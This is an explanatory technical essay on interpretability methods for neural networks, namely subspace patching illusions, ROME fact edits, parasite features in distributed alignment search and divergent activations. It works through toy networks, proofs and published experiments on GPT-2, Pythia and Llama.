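| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like the mixture in the small network. It loses most of its effect without its null-space part, and patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The null-space part also varies much more with the order of the names than the rest of the direction does. Using 100 dimensions instead of one did not solve the problem. IIA rose to 13% but fell to 2% when the researchers treated the null-space parts and the remaining parts as separate directions.

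They also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights, then patched it and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This produced a larger effect than the original direction. Random weights cannot have learned anything about names, so the effect seems to depend on where the MLP is in the model and not on what it computes.

Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find such directions in any unused MLP between two parts of a model that pass a signal through the residual stream. The signal is part of the MLP's input, and enough of it survives the nonlinear function that some direction varies with it. The output weights can write in any direction in the residual stream, so there is also a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues support both steps with measurements, but demonstrated the illusion itself on only two tasks.

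### Why they trusted the residual-stream direction

The null-space test must be adapted for the residual stream because later attention heads together read every direction in it, so no direction is truly disconnected. Makelov and colleagues instead removed whatever the three main name-copying heads do not read. They could do this only because Wang and colleagues had already identified those heads.

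They also compared the DAS direction with one they had found without DAS, by calculating which change in the residual stream would most shift the copying heads' attention from one name to the other. The cosine similarity was 0.78, whereas two random directions would have a similarity of about 0.03. Only the heads that Wang and colleagues had credited with the signal wrote different values to the DAS direction for the two name orders. They also looked at how the direction behaves on ordinary web text.

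They want this kind of evidence before anyone calls a subspace faithful. A good effect on the output isn't enough, and researchers should also find out which parts of the model write to the subspace and which read from it. They recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, because signals from earlier parts of the model cannot bypass the patched location there, while they can easily bypass an MLP.

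### From patches to fact edits

Makelov and colleagues then extended the criticism to a method that looks quite different. ROME, developed by Kevin Meng and colleagues, changes a fact that a model has learned, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. It does so by altering the output weights of one MLP:

$$W'=W+\mathbf{a}\mathbf{b}^{\top}$$

The change is *rank-one*, meaning it always shifts the MLP's output along the same vector $\mathbf{a}$, by an amount that depends on the activations along $\mathbf{b}$.

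In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that they could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones where causal tracing located it, even though it seems natural to make the edit where the model stores the fact. The tracing results did not indicate which MLP would be best to edit when replacing one fact with another.

To explain this, Makelov and colleagues first showed that the illusion occurs in factual recall. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they used DAS on GPT-2 XL to find a direction to patch so that the model would complete a prompt about one fact with the answer to the other. For example, patching in activations from a prompt about the Colosseum would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The patches often worked, but they stopped working without their null-space part, and patching the whole MLP had a negligible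 effect.

They then proved that every such patch has a matching rank-one edit. The edit adds $(\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{a}$ to the MLP's output, where $\mathbf{u}$ is the MLP's activations on the base prompt. To match the patch, we can set $\mathbf{a}$ to the vector the patch added to the output and choose any $\mathbf{b}$ for which $\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{u}=1$. So if an unused MLP contains an illusory patch, it also allows an edit that changes the fact.

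In the small network, patching along the mixture added 4 to the output, so a = 4. The activations were (1, 0, 1), so we can use b = (1, 0, 0). The output weights change from (0, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1), and the edited network returns 5 when x = 1. Patching neuron 3 also added 4, so it leads to the same edit. We can't tell from the edit which patch it came from, and the edit's success is no evidence that the network normally uses one pathway or the other.

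### How approximate the equivalence is

The edited network does not always give the same result as patching. When x = 2, it returns 10, whereas patching from 5 into 2 along either direction gives 5. The proof guarantees only that a patch and an edit have the same effect on the MLP's output for one word or word fragment in one prompt. Unlike a patch, an edit is permanent, so it also affects everything else the model processes. Makelov and colleagues tested how much this matters for the patched facts and found negligible differences in the model's answers.

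That is enough to explain why some successful edit should exist in a layer that doesn't store the fact. To explain why ROME's edits work there, they also had to go from edits to patches, and this step is much more approximate. They found that no ordinary patch could match ROME in practice, because the patching direction must have length 1, which limits the size of the change. They dropped this requirement and replaced the source activation with zero:

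$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

This resembles patching but copies nothing from another input. Makelov and colleagues chose $\mathbf{v}$ to imitate each ROME edit as closely as possible. In layers 20 to 35 of the model's 48, the two interventions raised the probability of the new answer by very similar amounts, and they also disturbed the MLP's overall output by very similar amounts. The imitation had almost no effect without its null-space part. But the researchers did not test whether related facts changed as they should, which would be a better check that the two interventions do the same thing.

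So "approximately equivalent" covers both an exact match at one point in one prompt and a good approximation of ROME, in some layers, by an operation that isn't quite patching. Patching and ROME are not interchangeable, although the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), says that patches imply "equivalent" edits. The result is a plausible explanation for the findings of Hase and colleagues, but it does not show that every successful ROME edit activates a dormant pathway.

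The fault is also different in editing, where the mistake is to conclude from a successful edit that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. Makelov and colleagues don't object to an edit that uses a dormant pathway, since the purpose of an edit is to change the model. Someone who only wants the model to give a new answer can therefore ignore this criticism.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They take the null-space test as the definition of an illusion, so a direction is illusory if patching along it works, but works much less well after we remove its null-space part. They apply the test to neuron 3 in the small network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues treat as sound.

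The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part is in the null space, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 using only the second part. The hidden activations differ by (4, 0, 4), whose dot product with (0, 0.4, 0.2) is 0.8. The patch therefore adds (0, 0.32, 0.16), and the output rises by 0.8, from 1 to 1.8. Patching along the whole direction gives 5, so the sound direction fails the test.

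Wu and colleagues think this is to be expected, because there is no reason for a network's activations to avoid the null space of its next step. The same geometry arises in ordinary patching, such as patching neuron 3. In GPT-2's MLP, the null space makes up three-quarters of the dimensions, so on average it contains three-quarters of the squared length of a single neuron's direction. If depending on the null space were enough to make a patch illusory, many ordinary neuron patches would be suspect.

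They also question why neuron 3 should count as the real pathway. If we rotate the hidden layer so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes one of its axes, the network computes x − x + x. Either positive term could be the one that copies the input. Makelov and colleagues make a similar point in an appendix, where a rotation gives the mixture the role that neuron 3 had.

The reply is just as critical of the experiments. The patches in the MLP reached an IIA of only 0 to 4.2%, while GPT-2 gets about 92% of the sentences right and DAS reached around 85% in earlier work on another model. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. They add that the log-odds measure can make a trivial change look large. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a reduction of about 50%, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. In the experiment on facts,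 Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so a patch could succeed just by producing the source's answer.

### How well the reply works

The output is 1.8 because the patch used the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.45, although the patching formula requires a length of 1. If we rescale the vector to (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5, so nothing is lost. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling, which Makelov and colleagues did in their code, would make the illusion look larger, but in this network it makes the illusion disappear.

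But this doesn't rescue the test, because the same thing happens with the mixture:

| Direction | Output from patching all of it | Null-space part removed | Null-space part removed, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions fail the test without rescaling, the sound one by more, and both pass with it. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't distinguish between the two in this network, although their own calculation supports a slightly different conclusion.

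The test fails here because the network's output is a single number. With these output weights, the output depends only on the activation along (0, 2, 1), so removing the null-space part of any direction leaves only its component along (0, 2, 1). The activation along that direction varies with x, so the direction isn't dormant.

In GPT-2, unlike in the small network, the real signal goes around the MLP. We can reproduce this in the small network by treating neurons 1 and 2 as an MLP and neuron 3 as the residual stream. The MLP's activations are then (x, 0), its output weights are (0, 2), and its null space is just neuron 1. Patching along the mixture still changes the final output from 1 to 5. Removing the null-space part leaves only neuron 2, which is zero on both inputs, so the patch does nothing, with or without rescaling. Patching the whole MLP also does nothing. This is close to what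 happened in GPT-2, and it suggests that the test is informative when the component under study is separate from the pathway that normally carries the signal.

The verdict therefore also depends on how we divide up the network. Makelov and colleagues accept this, and defend the usual division with evidence that attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work. They also accept that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. They think this is unlikely because it would have to happen in almost every MLP between two communicating parts of a model. Their best argument is probably the experiment with random weights, since training could not have created a pair of cancelling signals in those weights.

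The objection about low IIA is weaker than it looks. The model typically favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% cut in the log-odds would reduce this to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is not trivial. Several parts of the model contribute to the answer, so changing one rarely flips it. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, each attention head in layer 8 had an IIA of about 0% by itself, including two that Wang and colleagues had identified as important for this signal. A low IIA for one part therefore doesn't show that it contains nothing relevant.

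Still, a researcher who insisted on a high IIA would never have accepted the MLP direction. The objection to the experiment on facts is also good, and the conference version itself says that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Neither experiment found a dormant pathway that produces a high IIA on new inputs. The MLP direction in the name-completion task worked on new sentences but rarely flipped the answer, while the directions in the experiment on facts often flipped the answer, but nobody tested them on new facts.

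### A narrower criticism

The two groups mostly agree about the data. They also overlap, since Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. Wu and colleagues repeated the name-completion experiment and found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about which patches to be suspicious of. If a criticism also applies to cases that both sides accept, it should be stated more narrowly.

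Dependence on the null space isn't enough by itself to discredit a patch. We should be suspicious if, in addition, patching the whole component has little or no effect and the part of the direction outside the null space barely varies on ordinary inputs. The MLP direction in GPT-2 meets these conditions, at least approximately. The residual-stream direction doesn't, and neither does neuron 3, because patching the whole hidden layer gives the right output and the part of neuron 3's direction outside the null space varies with x.

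Under these conditions, the mixture in the original three-neuron network also does not count as an illusion. That seems right, since only our choice of coordinates makes neuron 3 look more genuine than the mixture. If we treat neurons 1 and 2 as a separate MLP, we again have reason to suspect that the mixture is an illusion.

The remaining criticism is still important for DAS. As the counterexample shows, a patch along a learned direction can succeed even if the component doesn't normally carry the information. The same criticism applies to any method that can choose freely among directions inside a component and treats a good effect on the output as proof of what the component does. It doesn't apply to patching whole components, because that inserts activations the component actually produced, with any dormant direction at its usual value. Patching individual neurons is less vulnerable to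 it than DAS because it can't combine neurons into new directions, but a single neuron could already be a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one.

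## Parasite features and the reach of a counterexample

One criticism from the dispute over subspace patching applies to learned directions that combine something a component ignores with a pathway it doesn't normally use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues extended this criticism to pairs of directions that a model may well use, but for unrelated purposes. They proved part of the extension, observed part of it in language models, and conjectured the rest.

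### How gender can seem to control a verb

English verbs depend on the subject's number and not its gender, so "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both take "is". A good test should reject the hypothesis that a language model follows an algorithm in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a model on which the usual test fails. They start with an ordinary language model and add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. The model also has a direction that controls the verb's number.

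Suppose the new neuron's activation is −3 for masculine subjects and 3 for feminine ones. The activation along the number direction is −1 for singular subjects, and the model writes "are" when that activation is positive. We patch from the woman's sentence into the man's along the diagonal between the two directions. The sentences differ by 6 on the new neuron, and the patch adds half of that, 3, to each direction.

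| | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −3 | −1 | is |
| Woman | 3 | −1 | is |
| Man, patched from woman along the diagonal | 0 | 2 | are |
| Man, with both values from woman | 3 | −1 | is |

The diagonal patch gives the answer that the absurd algorithm predicts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. An alignment map has joined two directions that the model itself doesn't connect: a *discriminative direction*, which separates inputs by some property, and a *steering direction*, which changes the output.

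They admit that it is hard to define when two directions are unconnected, but they think two conditions are generally sufficient. The two concepts should be unrelated in the training data, and moving along the discriminative direction should not affect the decision that the steering direction controls.

### The theorem for linear maps

The example works because the two genders are far apart. If the gender neuron were −1 or 1, the diagonal patch would add only 1 to the number activation and leave it at 0, on the boundary. No other single direction would do better, because with a rotation we have to use the same direction to measure the difference between the inputs and to write the change.

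An invertible linear map can also stretch and skew the activations, which removes this restriction. Patching one coordinate then gives

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}+\big(\mathbf{r}^{\top}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})\big)\,\mathbf{w}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ can be different directions. For example, we can describe the activations by two new coordinates, gender and "number minus twice gender". Patching only the first from woman into man raises gender from −1 to 1. The second coordinate has to stay the same, so number must rise by 4, from −1 to 3, and the model writes "are".

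Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a map exists under three assumptions:

- **Steering.** Some direction settles the output one way when the activation along it is above a threshold $\delta_{\text{steer}}$, and the other way when it is below $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$.
- **Discrimination.** Some direction puts all inputs with the property above $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ and all inputs without it below $-\delta_{\text{disc}}$.
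- **Separation.** The two directions are not parallel, and the inputs within each group are close enough together.

The last assumption is needed because swaps between the groups must change the output and swaps within a group must not. Suppose each swap moves the steering activation by $k$ times the difference along the discriminative direction. The groups are at least $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$ apart, so $k$ must be large enough to carry every input past the far threshold. It must also be small enough that differences within a group never carry an input across a threshold. Some value of $k$ meets both requirements if

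$$\frac{m+\delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}<\frac{e}{s}$$

where $m$ is the largest steering activation of any ordinary input, $e$ is the smallest distance from an ordinary input to a threshold, and $s$ is the widest spread within a group. If the gender activations lie within 0.1 of −1 or 1 and the steering thresholds are ±0.5, the left side is about 0.83 and the right side is 2.5. The map above has $k=2$, which lies between them.

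The proof also needs the network to already give the algorithm's answer, a condition that the theorem leaves out. For swaps within a group, the proof shows only that the output stays the same, and that output is correct only if the condition holds. The gender example doesn't meet it, because a swap between two women should produce "are" under the algorithm, but the model keeps writing "is". Two-digit addition meets the condition if the model adds correctly.

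### Rotations and the defence of linear maps

A second theorem covers rotations, which can't amplify the difference between the groups, so $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ must exceed $m+\delta_{\text{steer}}$, and the spreads within a group along the two directions must add up to less than $2e$. In the example, gender values of ±3 satisfy the first condition, but values of ±1 don't. The published proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which pushes the output the wrong way under the paper's definitions. Adding the two directions instead fixes this, and the rest of the argument still works.

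These theorems weaken the defence that distributed alignment search (DAS) avoids the problem with unrestricted maps if it is restricted to linear ones. Sutter, Minder and two colleagues, all of whom also co-wrote *Parasite Features*, had offered this defence. Their "linear" maps were rotations or reflections, but other researchers already use the larger class of linear maps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes DAS with any invertible matrix.

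The defence is still right about the original problem, because the new theorems need a suitable pair of directions and so don't show that a linear map can match any network to any algorithm. But they do show that requiring the map to be linear, or even a rotation, can't guarantee that a perfect score reflects how the network works. How often this matters depends on how often real models meet the theorems' assumptions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues expect the assumptions to hold often, but they don't report the gaps and spreads for the models they tested.

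### Finding parasite features in language models

For their experiments, the researchers used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, which they call *rotation+linear*. It rotates all the activations, then stretches the first two coordinates along two perpendicular axes and leaves the other coordinates unstretched. The stretch adds three adjustable numbers, an angle and two scales. The researchers then patched the first coordinate.

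The gender task used 400 pairs of sentences to train maps for the language model Pythia-1b and 50 new pairs to test them. All subjects were singular. When the two subjects had the same gender, the target was no change in the output, which avoids the gap in the theorem. Rotation-plus-linear maps had strong effects on the verb across layers and did better than plain rotations.

The experiment measures how much a patch raises the log-odds of the verb that the algorithm predicts. A score of 2.5 means the patch multiplied the odds by about 12, but it doesn't measure how often the model's preferred verb changed.

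Results from two other models complicate the comparison between maps:

| Best score in any layer | Rotation | Rotation-plus-linear |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5b | 2.03 | 2.83 |
| GPT2-Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |

Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave open whether the rotation found a parasite feature in GPT2-Medium. But the task links two things that aren't linked in English, so it is hard to see what else could have produced such a large effect. The effect is therefore some evidence that the problem also affects plain rotations in practice.

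The other main task was two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where the proposed algorithm stores whether to carry a one. A researcher might well believe this algorithm, unlike the gender one. If the model uses it, copying the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that DAS with a rotation produced the predicted answer in 54% of tests on average across layers, and 65% in the best layer. It suggests that the model may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which tested four-digit addition, rotations succeeded on only 1.6% and 12.5% of new swaps in two versions of a model.

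Sutter, Yao and colleagues then tried more flexible rotation-plus-linear maps, which were far more successful than rotations. Without further tests, it would look as if they had discovered a carry variable that rotations had missed.

They then changed the algorithm so that a carry adds some other number to the answer. Ordinary addition has no carry that adds 7, but the same kind of map matched the algorithm at least 96.6% of the time for every number from 1 to 9. This is probably the most convincing result in the paper, although it appears in an appendix. It shows that a high score for the correct algorithm is very weak evidence of a real carry variable, though it doesn't rule one out.

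Another test gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. The researchers trained a map to make the subject's topic, food or entertainment, control whether Llama called the sentence positive or negative. On words that had not appeared in training, the patch made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. Testing on new inputs can expose a map that acts as a lookup table, as it did with unfamiliar names, but this map still worked. A parasite feature can generalise because the two directions work the same way on new inputs.

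### Moving inputs around the plane

High scores don't distinguish a parasite feature from a more complicated but real one. To tell them apart, Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked at the plane formed by the two coordinates that the map stretches. They swept through points in the plane, moved a randomly chosen test input to each point, and recorded how the output changed.

In the addition task, inputs with and without a carry formed separate groups along one diagonal, and both groups lay in a region where the output didn't change. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay on either side, along the other diagonal. The gender task showed a similar pattern. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of map on real singular and plural subject-verb agreement. In that task, the inputs already lay in the regions that matched their outputs.

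The location of the ordinary inputs is better evidence than the angle between the diagonals, because stretching a plane changes the angles in it. If we move an input without a carry to where the inputs with a carry lie, both coordinates take realistic values and the answer stays the same. The answer changes only when we patch one coordinate by itself, which can move the input somewhere else in the plane. In the last row of the gender table, copying both values from the woman's sentence likewise leaves the verb as "is".

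Researchers who use DAS could therefore swap the whole plane as a routine check. If swapping the single coordinate has a large effect and swapping the plane has none, the coordinate probably doesn't carry the proposed variable. The paper reports only one comparison with a real feature, so it isn't yet clear how reliably this check distinguishes real features from parasite features.

### What the ablation can show

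The researchers also removed the plane from Llama's activations in the addition task and let the model finish its calculation.

| Part removed | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane found by the map | 98.8% |
| Random planes (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 require a carry. If the model stored the carry only in this plane, removing the plane should cause errors on a large share of problems. Accuracy dropped by only 0.3 percentage points, so it is very unlikely that the carry is stored only there.

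This result doesn't rule out that the model uses the plane. The accuracy is below the average for random planes by about 2.5 times the reported ±0.13, so this plane may matter slightly more than a random one. The paper doesn't specify whether ±0.13 is a standard deviation, a standard error or something else, so we can't tell how unusual the drop is.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that language models may compensate for parts that researchers remove. The plane could hold a carry signal that the model normally uses, and another part could take over when the plane is removed. Researchers could test this by checking whether later parts of the model behave differently after the removal. They could also remove the plane for real subject-verb agreement. If that did little harm either, a small drop in the addition task would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the carry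 plane.

A feature could still be parasitic even if removing it caused a large drop in performance. For example, a model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose between "is" and "are". Removing a plane that contains both the gender and number directions would then damage both abilities, even though the link from gender to verbs would still be spurious.

### Are the earlier illusions a special case?

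Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe the illusions found by Makelov, Lange and Nanda as a special case of parasite features. Both involve one direction that separates inputs and another that changes outputs, but the new definition drops several requirements:

| | Earlier illusion | Parasite feature |
|---|---|---|
| Direction that separates inputs | has no effect on the output | may carry information the model uses elsewhere |
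| Direction that changes the output | constant on ordinary inputs | may vary on ordinary inputs |
| Angle between them | a right angle | any angle, provided they aren't parallel |
| Concepts involved | usually the same one | may be unrelated |

Every parasite feature that uses the wider options in the last column falls outside the earlier definition. The claim holds only if every earlier illusion is also a parasite feature, and under the formal definitions that isn't always so. Makelov and colleagues require only that some value along a dormant direction would substantially change the output, for example by making the model less confident, whereas a steering direction must completely determine the output once the activation passes a threshold. The illusory direction in GPT-2 flipped only 4.2% of answers, and nobody has shown that pushing further would determine the rest. It also falls far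 short of matching the algorithm on every swap. The claim is right about the mechanism, but the definitions would include the best-known example only if they allowed partial effects.

The broader definition helps with Wu and colleagues' objection that a sound direction can also depend on the null space. Parasite features don't need one, so the objection doesn't apply to them directly. But a related difficulty remains, because whether two directions are unconnected can depend on how we describe the network. In the three-neuron network, rotating the coordinates was enough to make the illusory direction look like the real one.

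The gender task avoids this difficulty. The model writes "is" after both "man" and "woman", so no change of coordinates can make the proposed algorithm a correct account of its ordinary behaviour. In the addition task, the algorithm and the model give the same answers, so the case for a parasite feature has to depend on the sweep, the ablation and the tests with other numbers.

### From alignment maps to probes and SAEs

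The evidence that the criticism transfers is much stronger for some methods than for others:

| Method | Evidence that it can find parasite features |
|---|---|
| DAS with any invertible linear map | proved, if the assumptions hold |
| DAS with a rotation | proved under stricter assumptions, with suggestive results in GPT2-Medium |
| DAS with a rotation-plus-linear map | observed in language models |
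| Steering along a probe's direction | conjectured |
| Steering along an SAE's direction | conjectured |

The experiments add to the proofs because a map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn. They show that ordinary training can find parasite features with rotation-plus-linear maps, which are invertible linear maps and so belong to the class that the first theorem covers.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues speculate that a probe's direction might also steer an unrelated output. Probes do find directions that separate inputs. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), for example, reports that linear probes can read features of addition from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But researchers train a probe only to predict a property, whereas they train DAS to change the output. A probe's training doesn't reward it for including a steering direction unless the concept being steered is correlated with the probed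 property in the training data. If most of the feminine subjects were plural, a probe for gender could easily pick up grammatical number as well.

The gender task would be a good test of whether the criticism transfers. Researchers could train probes for gender on sentences in which gender and number are independent, add each probe's direction to the activations, and measure the effect on the verb. Random directions of the same length would give a baseline, and a change from "he" to "she" would confirm that steering works. The criticism would transfer if the probes changed the verb much more than random directions did, and if removing the part of each probe's direction that lies along the number direction eliminated this effect while the probes still predicted gender just as well. Repeating the experiment with correlated training data and many pairs of concepts would show how common the problem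 is.

SAEs look more vulnerable in one respect. They use one set of weights to measure how active a direction is and another to write it back into the activations, a freedom that a rotation lacks. But an SAE also has to rebuild the activations, so writing "plural" whenever it detects "feminine" increases its reconstruction error unless the two usually occur together. If they do, merging them could reduce the penalty on active directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues compare this to *feature absorption*, a known fault in which one SAE direction takes over part of another's function.

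Researchers could first test this on a small network with a disconnected gender neuron and a working number direction, so they know that gender has no effect. They would train SAEs on datasets that differ in how strongly gender and number are correlated, then look for a direction that responds to gender but changes the verb when increased. Finding one would show that SAEs can have this fault. To show that it matters in practice, they would have to find it in SAEs trained on a real language model, using sentences where gender and number vary independently, and find it more often than among randomly chosen SAE directions.

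## One fault measured across three intervention methods

The argument that probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can produce parasite features is based mostly on their resemblance to distributed alignment search (DAS). Looking for a fault in each method is a more direct way to find out whether it transfers. Grant and colleagues did this for the more basic worry that interventions put a network into states it never reaches by itself. They call such activations *divergent* and measured divergence in mean-difference patching, SAE reconstructions and DAS.

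### Swapping one coordinate

Suppose a network's activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on $(0, 0)$. If we take two points on the edge, $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$, and copy the first coordinate of the first point into the second point, we get $(r, r)$. This point is $\sqrt{r^2+r^2}=\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, about 41% further than any natural activation can be.

Most swaps are less extreme. If we pick both points at random from the disc, only about one swap in ten lands outside it, but if we try enough pairs, a swap will eventually land outside.

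Grant and colleagues prove that a set of activations is closed under such swaps only if it is a *Cartesian product*, meaning that any value one coordinate takes can occur with any values the others take. The four corners of a square qualify if its sides are parallel to the axes. Among convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes qualify.

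DAS rotates the axes before swapping coordinates. This would help if the natural activations filled a tilted box, but not if they filled a disc, because a disc has the same shape in any rotated axes. Copying every coordinate avoids the problem because the result is the source activation.

### Three methods in language models

The proof covers idealised shapes, so Grant and colleagues also measured what happens in real models.

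| Method | Change to the activations | Model | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, every layer | 100 contexts, four positions in each |
| SAE reconstruction | replaces the activations with the SAE's rebuilt version | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 activations |
| Boundless DAS, which also learns the size of the subspace | swaps the learned subspace between inputs | a Llama-based model, one layer | 1,000 activations |

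Their main measure was the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. As a baseline, they measured the distance between natural activations and the natural activations each intervention was supposed to imitate. The distance for intervened activations was above this baseline for all three methods. They also compared intervened and natural activations on other measures, such as the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations.

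This is good evidence that all three methods have the fault, but it doesn't support ranking them, because the tasks, layers and samples differ. Grant and colleagues also caution that divergence doesn't show that a method is invalid or that its conclusions are wrong.

In later work on steering, whether activations count as divergent depends on the definition. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering vectors, whether random or calculated from mean differences, almost surely move activations outside the set the model can produce on its own, though not necessarily far. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured how far steering, patching and added noise moved the activations of Gemma 3. The changed activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Natural activations at the same position differ from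 one another by about as much. Both results can be right, because an activation the model can't produce can still be very close to ones it does produce.

### Divergence that does no harm

The simplest harmless case is a change in the null space, which doesn't affect the next layer. Another harmless case involves two variables that vary together. Suppose the second affects the output only through its sign, and is 1 when the first is low and 3 when the first is high. Copying the 1 into a "high" input produces a combination that never occurs naturally, but the sign is still positive, so the output doesn't change. The unnatural combination therefore doesn't undermine a claim about which directions the output depends on.

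Divergence can do harm when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output under an intervention. The dormant directions in the dispute over subspace patching are one example.

### A unit that no ordinary input activates

Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit with four inputs and three ReLU units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1&=\text{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)\\
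u_2&=\text{ReLU}(h_2-0.5)\\
u_3&=\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B. The mean difference, A minus B, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class-B activations should turn them into class A.

| | Activations | Units | Score |
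|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches flip the class, but in case 1 the whole score comes from the third unit, which is zero for every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output would count the case 1 patch as a success but learn nothing from it about how the circuit normally recognises class A.

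The distance from natural activations doesn't show whether a patched activation uses the hidden unit. Both patched activations are about 0.87 from the nearest natural one, but only one uses the hidden unit.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched activations to the nearest point between the natural class-A activations. In case 1 that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the score is zero, so the flip disappears. They take this as confirmation that divergence caused the flip. But the case 2 activations move to the same point, and that flip disappears too. In case 2, the first unit passed its threshold only because the fourth input was still 0.5, and that input is always zero in class A. The projection therefore shows that both flips depended on divergence, but not which one used a hidden pathway.

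### Effects that appear only in some contexts

A patch can also cause a change that affects the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit so that it chooses between classes A, B and C, and add a context signal $c$ that counts towards C. After the patch in case 1, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores $c-0.5$. Ties go to A, so the circuit chooses A when $c=0$, as the researcher expects, but it chooses C when $c=1$.

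The same context wouldn't have this effect on a natural input, where the third unit is zero and C therefore scores $c-1$. When $c=1$, that score is 0, and C loses to another class. The patch has made the circuit more sensitive to the context, which a test using only $c=0$ would not reveal.

Researchers would have to test every possible context to rule out such effects. Grant and colleagues recommend that they at least report any divergence outside the null space and test their interventions in different contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of model merging, does both, and acknowledges that dormant effects could still exist even when behaviour doesn't change.

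### Keeping patches close to natural activations

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues use the *counterfactual latent loss*, an extra term in the training objective for DAS. If a patch should leave the network with one variable from the source and another from the base, they collect natural inputs that already have this combination of values. The average of their activations is the target, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{CL}}$, and the loss penalises the patched activations $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ for straying from it:

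$$\tfrac12\|\hat{\mathbf{h}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{CL}}\|^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat{\mathbf{h}},\mathbf{h}_{\text{CL}})$$

Adding a small amount of this loss to Boundless DAS reduced divergence in the language model without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A second version of the loss, which acts only on the subspaces matched to the algorithm's variables, was then tested on simulated activations with ten classes, two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions.

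| Training objective | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output after the patch | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Modified counterfactual latent loss alone | 0.007 | 0.999 |

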